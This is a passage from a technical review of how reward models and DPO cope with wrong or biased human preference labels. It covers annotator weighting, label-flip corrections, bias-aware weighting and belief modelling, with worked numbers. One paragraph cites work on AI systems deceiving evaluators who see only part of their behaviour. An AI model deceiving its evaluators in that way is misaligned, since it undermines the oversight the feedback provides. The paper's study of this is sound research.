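| Fact-checkers | 46% | 62% |
| Other annotators | 52% | 56% |

In the mixed dataset, the fact-checkers agree with one another when two answers have the same length, while the other annotators choose at random. With plenty of labels from each annotator, a model with a separate β for each would estimate that the fact-checkers are about seven times as reliable as the others. It would learn about 2.7 points for correctness and 1.4 for length, whereas equal weights give 0.6 and 0.9. Estimating reliability would therefore restore the right order here, with correctness worth more than length, even though the fact-checkers are a minority.

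These methods therefore favour the group whose choices are easiest to predict from a single set of scores, which depends on how decisive its members are as well as how many there are. If length were worth 3 points to the others instead of 1, they would agree with a random colleague 72% of the time, compared with 65% for the fact-checkers, and the advantage would go back to the people who miss errors. A developer who doesn't know how strongly annotators respond to surface features can't tell which group the methods will favour.

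LLM judges are especially likely to share blind spots because developers train them on similar data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that correlated errors undermine panels of such judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, n votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so nine votes are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44. Qian and colleagues caution that shared biases may remain even when judges agree more.

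Consistent judges aren't necessarily accurate either. The reliabilities that BT-σ learned correlated at 0.72 with the judges' agreement with people on summaries, but at 0.90 with how rarely each judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself in this way. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 LLM judges, found that judges could consistently repeat their verdicts and still be severely biased by an answer's position on the page.

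One response is to model the shared error explicitly. *From Many Voices to One* represents judges' scores as the result of true quality, correlations between judges and one or more hidden distractors, which could include length. Once the factors are separated, the developer still has to decide which of them is quality. In the fact-checking example, the labels would contain one pattern that follows length and another that follows correctness, and someone would have to read some answers to tell which was which.

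### Does weighting silence minorities?

An annotator who disagrees with the majority may have different values rather than be mistaken. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer brief answers by 2 points and 20% prefer detailed ones by 2 points. With equal weights, 73% of labels favour brevity and the learned gap is about 1. Crowd-BT would fit these labels best by assuming that the minority reverse every choice. It would then count their votes for detail as votes for brevity, and the gap would rise to 2. A method with only positive scales would assume that the minority choose at random, and would reach nearly the same gap.

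Aczel and colleagues' data show this tendency. The estimated quality of their unscreened raters correlated at 0.72 with agreement with the final ranking, and BBQ reduced the influence of raters who systematically disagreed with the majority. That is reasonable for spotting damage in a compressed image, but for a question about politics or tone, the same calculation would remove a point of view.

Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary of diverse opinions rather than the one correct answer. This answers the philosophical objection to assuming a single correct answer better than it answers the practical one, because annotators who depart from the summary still lose influence.

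A stronger reply is that equal weighting also does little for the minority. The reward model ranks brief answers first in both cases, and a policy under strong optimisation pressure will write mostly brief answers even with a gap of 1. People who prefer detail need a reward model that can represent their preference separately, not just their full weight in a shared one.

Developers can also check whether a low score reflects carelessness or a different taste by fitting separate ratings for each annotator, as Bradley and Terry did for their two pork tasters. These ratings would predict new choices well for a consistent annotator with minority tastes, but not for someone who clicks at random. A good fit shows only that a person chooses consistently, so an annotator who always prefers the longer answer would pass this test as easily as one who values detail. The related PEBS method adjusts for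 how each person uses the rating scale without discounting anyone's opinion, though it still starts from a single reward shared by all.

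## Can training detect wrong labels from the way they clash with the rest?

Even without annotator identities or repeated labels, a developer can compare each label with what the policy has learned from the others. If the policy strongly favours the answer that an annotator rejected, either the label or the policy is wrong. Methods that correct labels during training mostly assume that the label is wrong.

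### One error rate for the whole dataset

The simplest corrections assume that random errors reverse a known fraction f of the labels, and they adjust DPO's loss to allow for this without identifying which labels are wrong. If G = τ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) is the reward gap that the policy implies between the chosen and rejected answers, DPO's loss for one label is ℓ(G) = −log σ(G).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two such corrections. Conservative DPO, which they credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, mixes the loss for the label with the loss for its reverse:

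(1 − f) ℓ(G) + f ℓ(−G).

Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the second loss and rescales the result:

[(1 − f) ℓ(G) − f ℓ(−G)] / (1 − 2f).

Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the loss that the correct labels would have given.

The table compares the methods at f = 20%. The last column shows the gap that each method would learn from unlimited labels in the earlier example of the correct short answer and the wrong long one. In this example, the true gap is 2 points, annotators notice both qualities, and 20% of their labels are reversed at random.

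| Method | Push from a label | Gap learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 − σ(G) | 1.0 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.8 − σ(G) | 0.6 |
| Robust DPO | 1.33 − σ(G) | 2.0 |

Both corrections shift every label's push on the policy by the same amount, whether the label fits the policy or contradicts it, so neither can single out a wrong label.

Random reversals already shrink the gap, and conservative DPO shrinks it again, but it also limits overconfidence. When a pair has only one label, ordinary DPO can keep widening the gap forever, while conservative DPO stops widening it at 1.4. Robust DPO recovers the true gap on average, but a single label never stops pushing the gap wider, so only other labels can hold it back.

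Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO's error is at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2f), where d is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of labels. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes the developer knows f. In practice, the developer has to choose f by testing several values on held-out data.

### A separate weight for every label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label its own weight w between 0 and 1. This is the probability that the label reports the true preference instead of its opposite. Let m measure the agreement between the policy and the label:

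m = 2σ(G) − 1.

It is close to 1 if the policy strongly favours the chosen answer, 0 if the policy is undecided, and close to −1 if the policy strongly favours the rejected answer. The probability of the observed label is then

1/2 + (w − 1/2)m.

This is Crowd-BT's formula with a separate value for each label instead of one for each annotator. Ordinary DPO sets every w to 1. When w = 0, training treats the label as reversed.

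One weight per label gives the method too much freedom. If it simply chose the most probable weights, it would set w to 0 for every label that contradicted the policy, however slightly. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty for lowering a weight. With u = −log w, the penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) up to u = aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that.

The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises steeply at first, so a label that the policy only mildly contradicts keeps its full weight. It then flattens out, so a strong enough contradiction can reverse the label completely.

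Training starts with ordinary DPO, because the first weights have to come from a policy that has learned something. It then alternates between updating the weights and training the policy with them. The weight is 1 whenever m is zero or positive. For a negative m, the update is

new w = k(1 − m) / (2|m|(1 + k)), or 1 if this is larger,

where k = λ + log(w)/a is the penalty's slope at the current weight. If k is zero or negative, the new weight is 0.

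Before computing m for this update, the method divides the gaps by a measure of their spread. Without this step, the gaps would grow during training, and the method would flag more and more labels.

### One label worked through

For example, an annotator chose the answer that says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but the policy has learned from other medical labels to favour the warning by 2 points. If the spread of the gaps is 1 point, dividing by it changes nothing, so G = −2 and m = −0.76.

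Luo and colleagues' settings for language models correspond to λ = 1.34 and a = 3.96. These settings lower the weight of any label with m below −0.40, so this one qualifies. The first update gives

w = 1.34 × 1.76 / (2 × 0.76 × 2.34) = 0.66.

The slope k then falls to 1.24, and the next update gives a weight of 0.64, where it settles. In ordinary DPO, this label would push the policy towards the dangerous answer with a strength of 0.88. At a weight of 0.64, the strength is 0.07.

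Under these settings no weight can fall below 0.54, so training can nearly ignore a label but never reverse it. With other settings that Luo and colleagues tried in simulations, this label's weight would fall to 0, and the policy would learn from it as if the annotator had chosen the warning.

### Fine-tuning with reversed labels

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgements. They reversed up to 30% of the labels at random and trained for two passes through the data. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true error rate.

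They also included PLC-DPO, from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which divides each label's influence among the possibilities that it is correct, that it is reversed, and that the two answers are tied. The shares depend on how the policy's gap for that label compares with recent gaps. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each policy's answers to those of a policy trained with DPO on the original labels.

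| Method | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Reversing 30% of the labels did no visible harm to the last two methods. Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, which would make sense if it shrinks gaps that are already too small.

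Despite these win rates, reliability-weighted DPO found fewer than a third of the reversed labels. Of 1,000 labels, 200 of them reversed, it lowered the weights of about 152, and only 61 of those were reversed. The other 91 were original labels, though some may have been real mistakes in UltraFeedback, since nobody checked them.

PLC-DPO reached the same win rates, although by Luo and colleagues' calculation its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. They computed this from the final policy, which had already trained on the reversed labels, so PLC-DPO may have targeted them better earlier in training. Cho and colleagues' own test gives some support for this. When they corrupted 20% of the labels, a reversed label had a higher "reversed" share than an unreversed one about 73% of the time.

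Even so, much of the gain probably doesn't come from correcting particular labels. Both methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were reversed. With 30% of labels reversed, the judge preferred the answers from reliability-weighted DPO, but that method predicted the original labels on new pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO did (61.2% compared with 65.3%). Reducing the influence of any label that strongly contradicts the policy may help training for other reasons.

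The protection also took time to appear. After one epoch, reliability-weighted DPO's win rate was 48.8% with no labels reversed and 31.6% with 30% reversed, a steeper drop than ordinary DPO's. Luo and colleagues attribute the later improvement to wider gaps, which make reversed labels easier to recognise.

### How much one label can reveal

No method can reliably find a reversed label on a close pair. Suppose a developer somehow knows that the true reward gap between two answers is d, and has one label that is equally likely to be reversed or not. The best rule is to call it reversed if it favours the worse answer. But an unreversed label also favours the worse answer some of the time, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for ordinary mistakes. Luo and colleagues show that the lowest possible error rate is

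1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

The table gives this limit, then applies the same reasoning to a dataset in which random errors reverse 20% of the labels.

| True gap | Lowest possible error rate | Chance that a label favouring the worse answer is a reversal, if 20% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 83% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99% |

At a gap of 1, a label favoring the worse answer is more likely to be an ordinary mistake than a reversal, even if we know the true gap. More labels on other pairs cannot help distinguish the two, but a second label on the same pair would.

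Finding every reversed label is harder still, because a larger dataset has more chances for a mistake. Luo and colleagues prove that it requires the true gap on every pair to be somewhat larger than the logarithm of the number of labels. For 20,000 labels the logarithm is about 10, and with a gap that large, annotators would choose the worse answer about once in 20,000 comparisons.

They also prove a more encouraging result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the gaps grow fast enough as the dataset grows, the method finds nearly all the reversed labels and learns the correct relative weights of the features, even if a fixed share of the labels is reversed. The guarantee does not cover the overall size of the rewards, which depends on close pairs, or the settings used for the language model, under which no label is ever reversed.

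The method worked much better in simulations with a reward of this form than it did on the language model. When only pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5 had reversed labels, it flagged 95% of the reversals and 0.8% of the correct labels. The difference suggests that a language model estimates the true gaps much less accurately than a correctly specified formula does.

### Estimating each label's chance of being right

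Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a revised version of *Robust Preference Optimization*, use the expectation-maximisation (EM) procedure behind Dawid and Skene's method. If p is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice and h is the annotator's reliability, the chance that the label is right is

hp / (hp + (1 − h)(1 − p)).

The method then trains on the label and its reverse in proportion to these chances, and sets h to the average chance that the annotator's labels are right. For the ibuprofen label, p is 0.12. With h = 0.9, the label has a 55% chance of being right, so it has only slightly more influence than its reverse.

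The formula can treat each annotator separately, but the main experiments used datasets that don't identify the annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The chance then depends only on the policy's gap and one shared number. They prove that the method can recover the true h, but the proof assumes a model that already predicts the true preferences perfectly.

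On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%. That result depended on starting h at 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99, the win rate was only about 31%.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) discards suspicious labels instead of reweighting them. It trains the policy, drops the 20% of labels with the highest loss, and repeats. Ordinary DPO is badly suited to this because it gives the most influence to the labels that most contradict the policy, which helps the policy memorise mistakes. ROPO's loss gives these labels less influence. With the settings in the main experiments, a label that contradicts the policy by 4 points has less than a third of the influence of one on which the policy is undecided.

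This change made the filter more accurate. In a test on summaries, 60% of the labels with the highest ROPO loss had been reversed, compared with about 34% for DPO's loss. When Liang and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels, the Mistral model's win rate fell from 79.0% to 75.8% with ROPO and from 63.0% to 49.6% with DPO. But ROPO was already 16 points ahead with no labels reversed. ROPO also generates new answers to the prompts it drops, which ordinary DPO does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

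These gains have not carried over well to other researchers' tests. Cho and colleagues compared several methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and measured how often each beat DPO trained on the same data. RE-PO averaged 49.2% and ROPO 46.7%, both slightly worse than DPO with no correction, while PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%. Cho and colleagues used one fixed recipe for each method, which may have put their rivals at a disadvantage. ROPO reached 59.6% on the original UltraFeedback labels, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

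### When the correct labels clash

In the ibuprofen example, the other labels had taught the policy to favour the warning. Suppose instead that most annotators couldn't check medical facts and chose whichever answer sounded more reassuring. The policy would then favour the dangerous answer, perhaps by 2 points. If a pharmacist chose the warning, the method would almost ignore that label, just as it did the mistaken one before.

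Correcting for one overall error rate also makes this problem worse. When only 30% of annotators check facts, the wrong long answer leads the correct short one by 0.19 points. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels are randomly reversed and uses robust DPO would widen the lead to 0.32. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the policy would then write the correct answer 4% of the time instead of 13%.

A minority of wrong labels can mislead these methods. Suppose the correct answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, and annotators always choose the longer answer. Then 20% of the labels are wrong, but a policy that rewards length alone agrees with every label. No label clashes with the rest, so all of them keep their full weight. If a few careful annotators chose the shorter answer where it was correct, only those correct labels would clash with the rest.

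Luo and colleagues' guarantee requires the first DPO fit to point in nearly the right direction, and they note that a minority of errors tied to a feature can prevent this. If the first fit follows the wrong feature, their method stays near that fit.

Most of the fine-tuning tests avoid this situation because they reverse labels at random. This lets researchers know exactly which labels are wrong, and Liang and colleagues call it the standard assumption. But random reversals are the milder problem, because they only shrink the learned rewards. They also have no pattern for the policy to learn, so a clash between a label and the policy is a useful clue that the label is wrong. Success on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect errors that follow length or confident tone.

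Luo and colleagues did simulate errors tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the learned direction and the true one, where 0° means that every feature has the right relative importance. The table shows the average angles for the version in which the errors pulled DPO away from the true direction.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO | DPO on the correct labels |
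|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

The method corrected a small part of the error at low rates and none of it at 40%, where the other methods in the comparison did no better. Even the small gains may be overstated, because Luo and colleagues chose each method's settings using a held-out set of correct labels, which a developer with only noisy data would not have.

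Cho and colleagues mention a related weakness in PLC-DPO, which can go wrong if the policy and its starting model share systematic errors. They suggest running ordinary DPO for longer before the corrections begin. That would help if the early gaps were merely unreliable, but if most of the labels favoured longer responses, it would also give the policy more time to learn that preference.

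## Does outside information about difficulty or bias help?

A method that uses only the labels can't distinguish a pharmacist's correct choice from a careless mistake if both disagree with the majority. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as how many annotators can check a fact or which choices follow a known bias.

Even a rough figure may be enough. In the earlier group, 30% of annotators check facts and the rest judge by length. When two answers have the same length, the correct one gets 63.6% of the labels. Annotators who don't check facts choose between such answers at random. If a share q of annotators check facts and correctness is worth c points, then

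0.636 = qσ(c) + (1 − q)/2.

One equation can't determine both q and c, no matter how many labels the developer collects. But a developer who learns q another way, perhaps by recording which annotators open a source, can solve for c.

| Assumed share who check facts | Points for correctness |
|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 0.6 |
| 60% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 1.7 |
| 30% (the true share) | 3.0 |

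Length is worth 1 point, so correctness comes out ahead of length if the assumed share is anywhere from 30% to about 59%.

Methods that rely on labels alone can perform poorly when labeling errors depend on a feature of the options being compared. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested such errors in simulated control tasks. In some settings, these errors significantly worsened the results of a leading method designed to withstand wrong labels.

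### Adjusting for hard questions

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how likely an annotator's choice is to match their true preferences. In tests where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models from existing methods did. The abstract does not give the formula, the data, the baselines or the size of the improvement. Horter and colleagues describe the approach as changing the reliability scale β with the estimated difficulty of the question. The estimate can come from clicks, time spent or a model's prediction.

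A simple version of this idea gives harder questions a lower β. In the earlier example, 90% of annotators check facts on easy questions and 10% do on hard ones, so a correct short answer beats a wrong long one 82% of the time on easy questions and 33% on hard ones. A reward model that learns a single gap for both kinds of question scores the correct answer 0.3 points higher. Setting β to 0.2 on the hard questions raises the gap to 1.2 points, closer to the true gap of 2, because the easy questions then have more influence.

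The same adjustment makes the error worse if the reward model learns the two kinds of question separately. Without the adjustment, the wrong answer leads by 0.7 points on hard questions. With β at 0.2, the lead grows to 3.5, because under the adjusted formula a modest majority among unreliable annotators implies a large gap. Multiplying the loss on hard questions by a small weight instead would keep the lead at 0.7 points but would not remove it. Information about difficulty therefore helps only if the reward model applies what it learns on easy questions to hard ones.

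### Discounting choices that follow a known bias

Horter and colleagues adjust β for the choice as well as the question. An LLM judge estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = σ(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The experiment on the larger of the two datasets used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which makes the formula almost an on-off switch.

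| Judge's estimate D | β |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

In the Linda problem, an annotator who says Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller gets a high D and a low β. An annotator with statistical training who avoids this mistake keeps nearly full weight, although the question is just as misleading for both.

The researchers tested the method on multiple-choice questions that tend to provoke biased answers. The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. They reduced each question to one sound option and one biased option, and simulated annotators who chose the biased option three times as often as the sound one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it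 to train a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the model chose the sound option on new questions.

| | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with a fixed β | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Trained with β from the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The BRU test had only 21 questions, so its improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance. The CogBias improvement could not.

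The researchers tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and none helped. Let g be the reward of the sound option minus that of the biased one. Since a quarter of the labels favour the sound option, training fits

βg = log(1/3) = −1.1, so g = −1.1/β.

Changing β only rescales the reward, so the biased option still leads, by 1.1 points at β = 1 and by 11 points at β = 0.1. After reinforcement learning, the option preferred in 25% of the labels makes up about 2% of the model's answers. Assigning β at random also failed, because random values don't give more weight to the sound labels.

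Once the two kinds of label have different values of β, the order can change. For a single question with three biased labels and one sound one, the sound option comes first if

β(sound) > 3 × β(biased).

If the judge gives the sound choice a D of 0.3 and the biased choices a D of 0.5, the ratio is about 20 and the sound option leads by 2.6 points. A larger biased majority requires a larger ratio. The method reached 82.7% on CogBias with equal numbers of biased and sound labels, and 53.5% with five biased labels for each sound one.

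This condition also explains why a β based only on the question failed in the same study. If every label on a question has the same β, the biased majority of labels outweighs the rest. When Horter and colleagues removed the information about which answer the annotator had chosen, accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β. With only that information, accuracy was 54.6%. This is a harsh test of adjusting for difficulty, however, because every question had the same biased majority, so the reward model had no easy questions with mostly sound labels to learn from.

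### How much depends on the judge?

The average of 67.6% combines very different results. The method improved on a fixed β by more than 80 points for the 21 bias types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most 1 point for the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate.

Horter and colleagues note that even these poor judgements did not make the results worse. But a model trained with a fixed β already chose the sound option only about 1.7% of the time, so it could hardly have done worse. For bias types that the judge can't recognise, a developer would probably do better not to train on the labels.

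In these experiments, the judge was also more accurate than the models trained with its help. It identified the more biased option 82.2% of the time on CogBias and 98.0% on BRU, where the researchers used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Each question had only two options, so identifying the more biased one also answered the question. A developer might get better results by training directly on the judge's choices and ignoring the annotators. Horter and colleagues did not test this, so their experiments don't show what the human labels would add.

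The method needs some known answers as well. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each CogBias type to find the types that the judge consistently scored backwards, and reversed its scores for those. They also chose k and θ using questions with known answers. This is far less work than checking every label, but the developer has to know in advance which biases to look for.

All the biased labels were simulated, and the model only had to answer A or B. Real annotators may show several biases at once when they compare two long answers, or they may not know that two drugs interact. Missing a drug interaction isn't one of the classic biases, and the judge would need medical knowledge to detect it.

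### Predicting errors from length and other features

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict errors from measurable features of a pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, uses the answers' lengths, how probable the policy makes each answer, and the reward gap that the policy implies. A logistic regression converts these features into ε, the probability that something reversed the label. The method then uses Crowd-BT's formula, with 1 − ε in place of the annotator's probability h of labelling honestly. If p is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice, the label's push on the policy becomes

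(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p).

For a label that contradicts the policy by 2 points, the push is 0.88 when ε is 0 and 0.43 when ε is 0.1. It falls to zero when ε is 0.5. When ε is above 0.5, the push is negative and training treats the label as reversed.

The researchers created errors by reversing every label to which a formula of the same kind gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. They then limited the method to the length features, so it could not match the error formula exactly. The table shows results on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels reversed. Accuracy is the share of original labels predicted correctly. The win rate compares each policy's answers with the starting model's, using an LLM judge.

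| Model | Accuracy: ordinary DPO | Accuracy: flipping-aware DPO | Win rate: ordinary DPO | Win rate: flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

These are large gains, but the test suits the method unusually well. The errors followed a fixed rule based on the kinds of features the method was designed to use, and length alone was enough to detect most of the pattern. The method's estimated flip probabilities had a 0.94 correlation with the true ones. People's mistakes rarely follow such a sharp rule. With no labels deliberately reversed, the method still improved the Pythia model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate hardly changed.

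The features also stay the same if the two answers swap places. The method can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that the mistake is usually choosing the longer answer. When one answer is short and correct and the other is long and wrong, the method gives the fact-checkers' labels the same ε as everyone else's. If ε is 0.2, the wrong answer's lead grows from 0.19 to 0.32 points, as it did with robust DPO.

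The arena formula that Zilinskas and colleagues used has a separate term for which answer is longer. A developer could fit this term and then leave it out when scoring answers. In the example, a reward model trained on all six pairings gives correctness 0.6 points and length 0.9. Without the length term, the correct short answer leads the wrong long one by 0.6. At an optimisation pressure of η = 10, a policy choosing between the two would write the correct one more than 99% of the time. But annotators in this example do value length, at 1 point, and leaving out the term discards that preference too.

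Real data seldom show how much of a preference for length is a mistake. In *JudgmentBench*, the better legal documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues estimate, under one set of assumptions, that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in choosing the better document. They caution that this isn't necessarily bias, since longer documents may also be better. Removing the entire effect of length could therefore discard many of the lawyers' correct choices.

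### Response time

People often choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use this tendency to learn the size of a reward gap as well as its direction. They sort each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest, and train the reward model to give faster choices larger gaps. For two choices with gaps s₁ (the faster) and s₂, the probability of this ranking is

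e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

With only one choice, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The method compares each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times, so it doesn't treat slow readers as indecisive.

With simulated annotators whose response times reflected the strength of their preferences, the method matched ordinary training with 61–83% as much data. It performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these times may have included too much other work, because annotators also had to rate several qualities and explain their choices.

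Other signs of preference strength worked better on the same data. Using agreement among MultiPref's four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points, and the resulting model matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But this signal requires several labels per pair, which most datasets lack. Using the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

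Even with cleaner timing data, a fast choice isn't necessarily correct. An annotator can see at a glance which answer is longer, but may need minutes to check a fact. If the people who judge by length are also the quickest, a method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would reward length even more. Comparing times only within each annotator's work would reduce this problem, but someone who checks facts on only some pairs would still choose fastest on the unchecked ones.

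### Modelling what the annotator believed

A wrong choice can still show what an annotator values if the developer knows what the annotator believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a theory of how to use this information.

Suppose annotators compare an answer that says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and one that warns against the combination. They think the first is 80% likely to be correct and the second 30%. If they value correctness at c points, the dangerous answer looks 0.5c points better to them. If 82% choose it, ordinary training would score it 1.5 points higher than the warning. A developer who knows the annotators' beliefs can instead solve 0.5c = 1.5 to get c = 3, which means they care a great deal about correctness. Once a pharmacist confirms that the warning is right, the developer can score it 3 points higher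 than the dangerous answer.

The belief model uses these labels as evidence, whereas discounting would have discarded them. Using the model requires knowing what the annotators believed and which answer is correct, and the annotators must have thought one answer was more likely to be correct than the other. If they thought each answer was 50% likely to be correct, correctness didn't affect their choice, so the labels provide no information about c.

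*When Your AIs Deceive You* established a similar limit for evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. Even if the developer knows and accounts for what the evaluators could see, the feedback determines the reward in some cases and leaves it ambiguous in others. Lang and Forré analyse when ambiguity remains, and introduce a condition called belief model covering, which relaxes the need for a precise model of the evaluators' beliefs. They also offer a preliminary proposal to adapt a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) so that its internal representations imitate those beliefs.

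### Trusting the judge instead of the annotator

One objection to using an LLM judge is that the developer then has to trust the judge. If the judge is biased towards confident prose, it may rate a confident mistake as unbiased and a hesitant correct choice as biased. The mistake would then keep its full weight, while the correct choice would count for less.

Horter and colleagues reply that recognising a bias can be easier than avoiding it. Their results fit this view, since the Mistral judge identified the biased option more reliably than the untrained Mistral model avoided it. The comparison is imperfect, because the judge had been trained to follow instructions and the researchers had corrected its scores using known answers.

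They also added random errors to the judge's scores and recalculated β. Even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, the average difference in β was larger where the judge was right than where it was wrong. But they did not retrain the model with these scores. When there are three biased labels for each sound one, a small difference in the right direction isn't enough, because β has to be more than three times as high for the sound label.

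A better reason to accept a judge is that a developer can test it. Twenty examples per bias were enough to reveal some types on which the judge was consistently wrong, and a developer could stop using it for types where it does no better than chance. Testing every annotator on every kind of question would take far more work. But the test can't reveal errors that the people who wrote its answer key also missed.

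### Overriding what people chose

Another objection is that it is paternalistic to decide that people did not really prefer what they chose. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they discount choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people reason badly. They assume that people have true preferences that bias can obscure. They cite earlier work in which people sometimes wanted a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction instead of its literal wording.

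This defence works well for the Linda problem. An annotator who wants the more probable description but makes a logical mistake has no reason to want a language model to repeat it. Ordinary training also relies on an interpretation of the choice, namely that it reflects what the annotator values.

The defence is weaker when the supposed bias could be a reasonable preference. Horter and colleagues mention people's tendency to favour immediate rewards over delayed ones. Someone who prefers a smaller payment today may be impatient, or may have rent due tomorrow. A judge that sees only the question and the choice can't distinguish the two cases.

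Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They point to sixty years of behavioural research showing that people give answers without holding a real opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. They say this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI. There may then be no true preference for a better β to recover, and the result would instead reflect the judge's idea of a rational choice. They argue that researchers should establish whether labels measure genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them.

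A milder intervention is to discount doubtful labels without reversing them. In Horter and colleagues' method, β never falls below zero, so a choice can lose its influence but never count for the opposite answer. Flipping-aware DPO reverses the choice when ε is above one half. Discounting can still overrule a majority, because it is designed to let one sound label outweigh three biased ones.

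## Does it work better to collect labels differently?

If none of the people who compared two medical answers checked the facts, no weighting of their labels can show which answer is correct, so the developer needs a judgement from someone who did check. In the earlier group, where 30% of annotators check facts, a correct short answer gets 45% of the labels against a wrong long one. If 60% checked, it would get 64%. A policy choosing between the two at an optimisation pressure of η = 10 would then write the correct answer more than 99% of the time, instead of 13%. Developers can try to raise the share of annotators who check by choosing annotators, paying for careful work, changing the questions or helping people check.

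### Choosing whom to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that sending each question to the most accurate annotator available isn't always best, because an annotator's occasional mistakes help to show how much better one answer is than the other.

For a given gap Δ, the Fisher information from the earlier formula, β²p(1 − p), is highest when βΔ is about 2.4. An annotator with that β picks the better answer 92% of the time. For answers 3 points apart, the best β is 0.8, and an annotator with that β provides about five times as much information about the gap as one with a β of 2.

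A developer who doesn't yet know which answer is better should still ask a reliable annotator. Barnett and colleagues tested a method that estimates, before each question, which annotator's reply would most reduce the error in the learned reward. They used 21 simulated annotators comparing restaurants, with β between 0 and 4. The method began with the most reliable annotators and moved to less reliable ones as its estimate of the order became more certain. Across 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most reliable annotator did.

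The method assumes that the developer already knows each annotator's β. It also matters less to a developer who only wants to keep the best of several answers, since that requires only the order of the answers, not the gaps between their scores.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost for consulting annotators. At each step, the system either acts on what it has learned or consults an annotator. In one simulation, it recommends conferences to a PhD student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. One professor answers at random, one has a β of 0.01, and one almost never makes a mistake.

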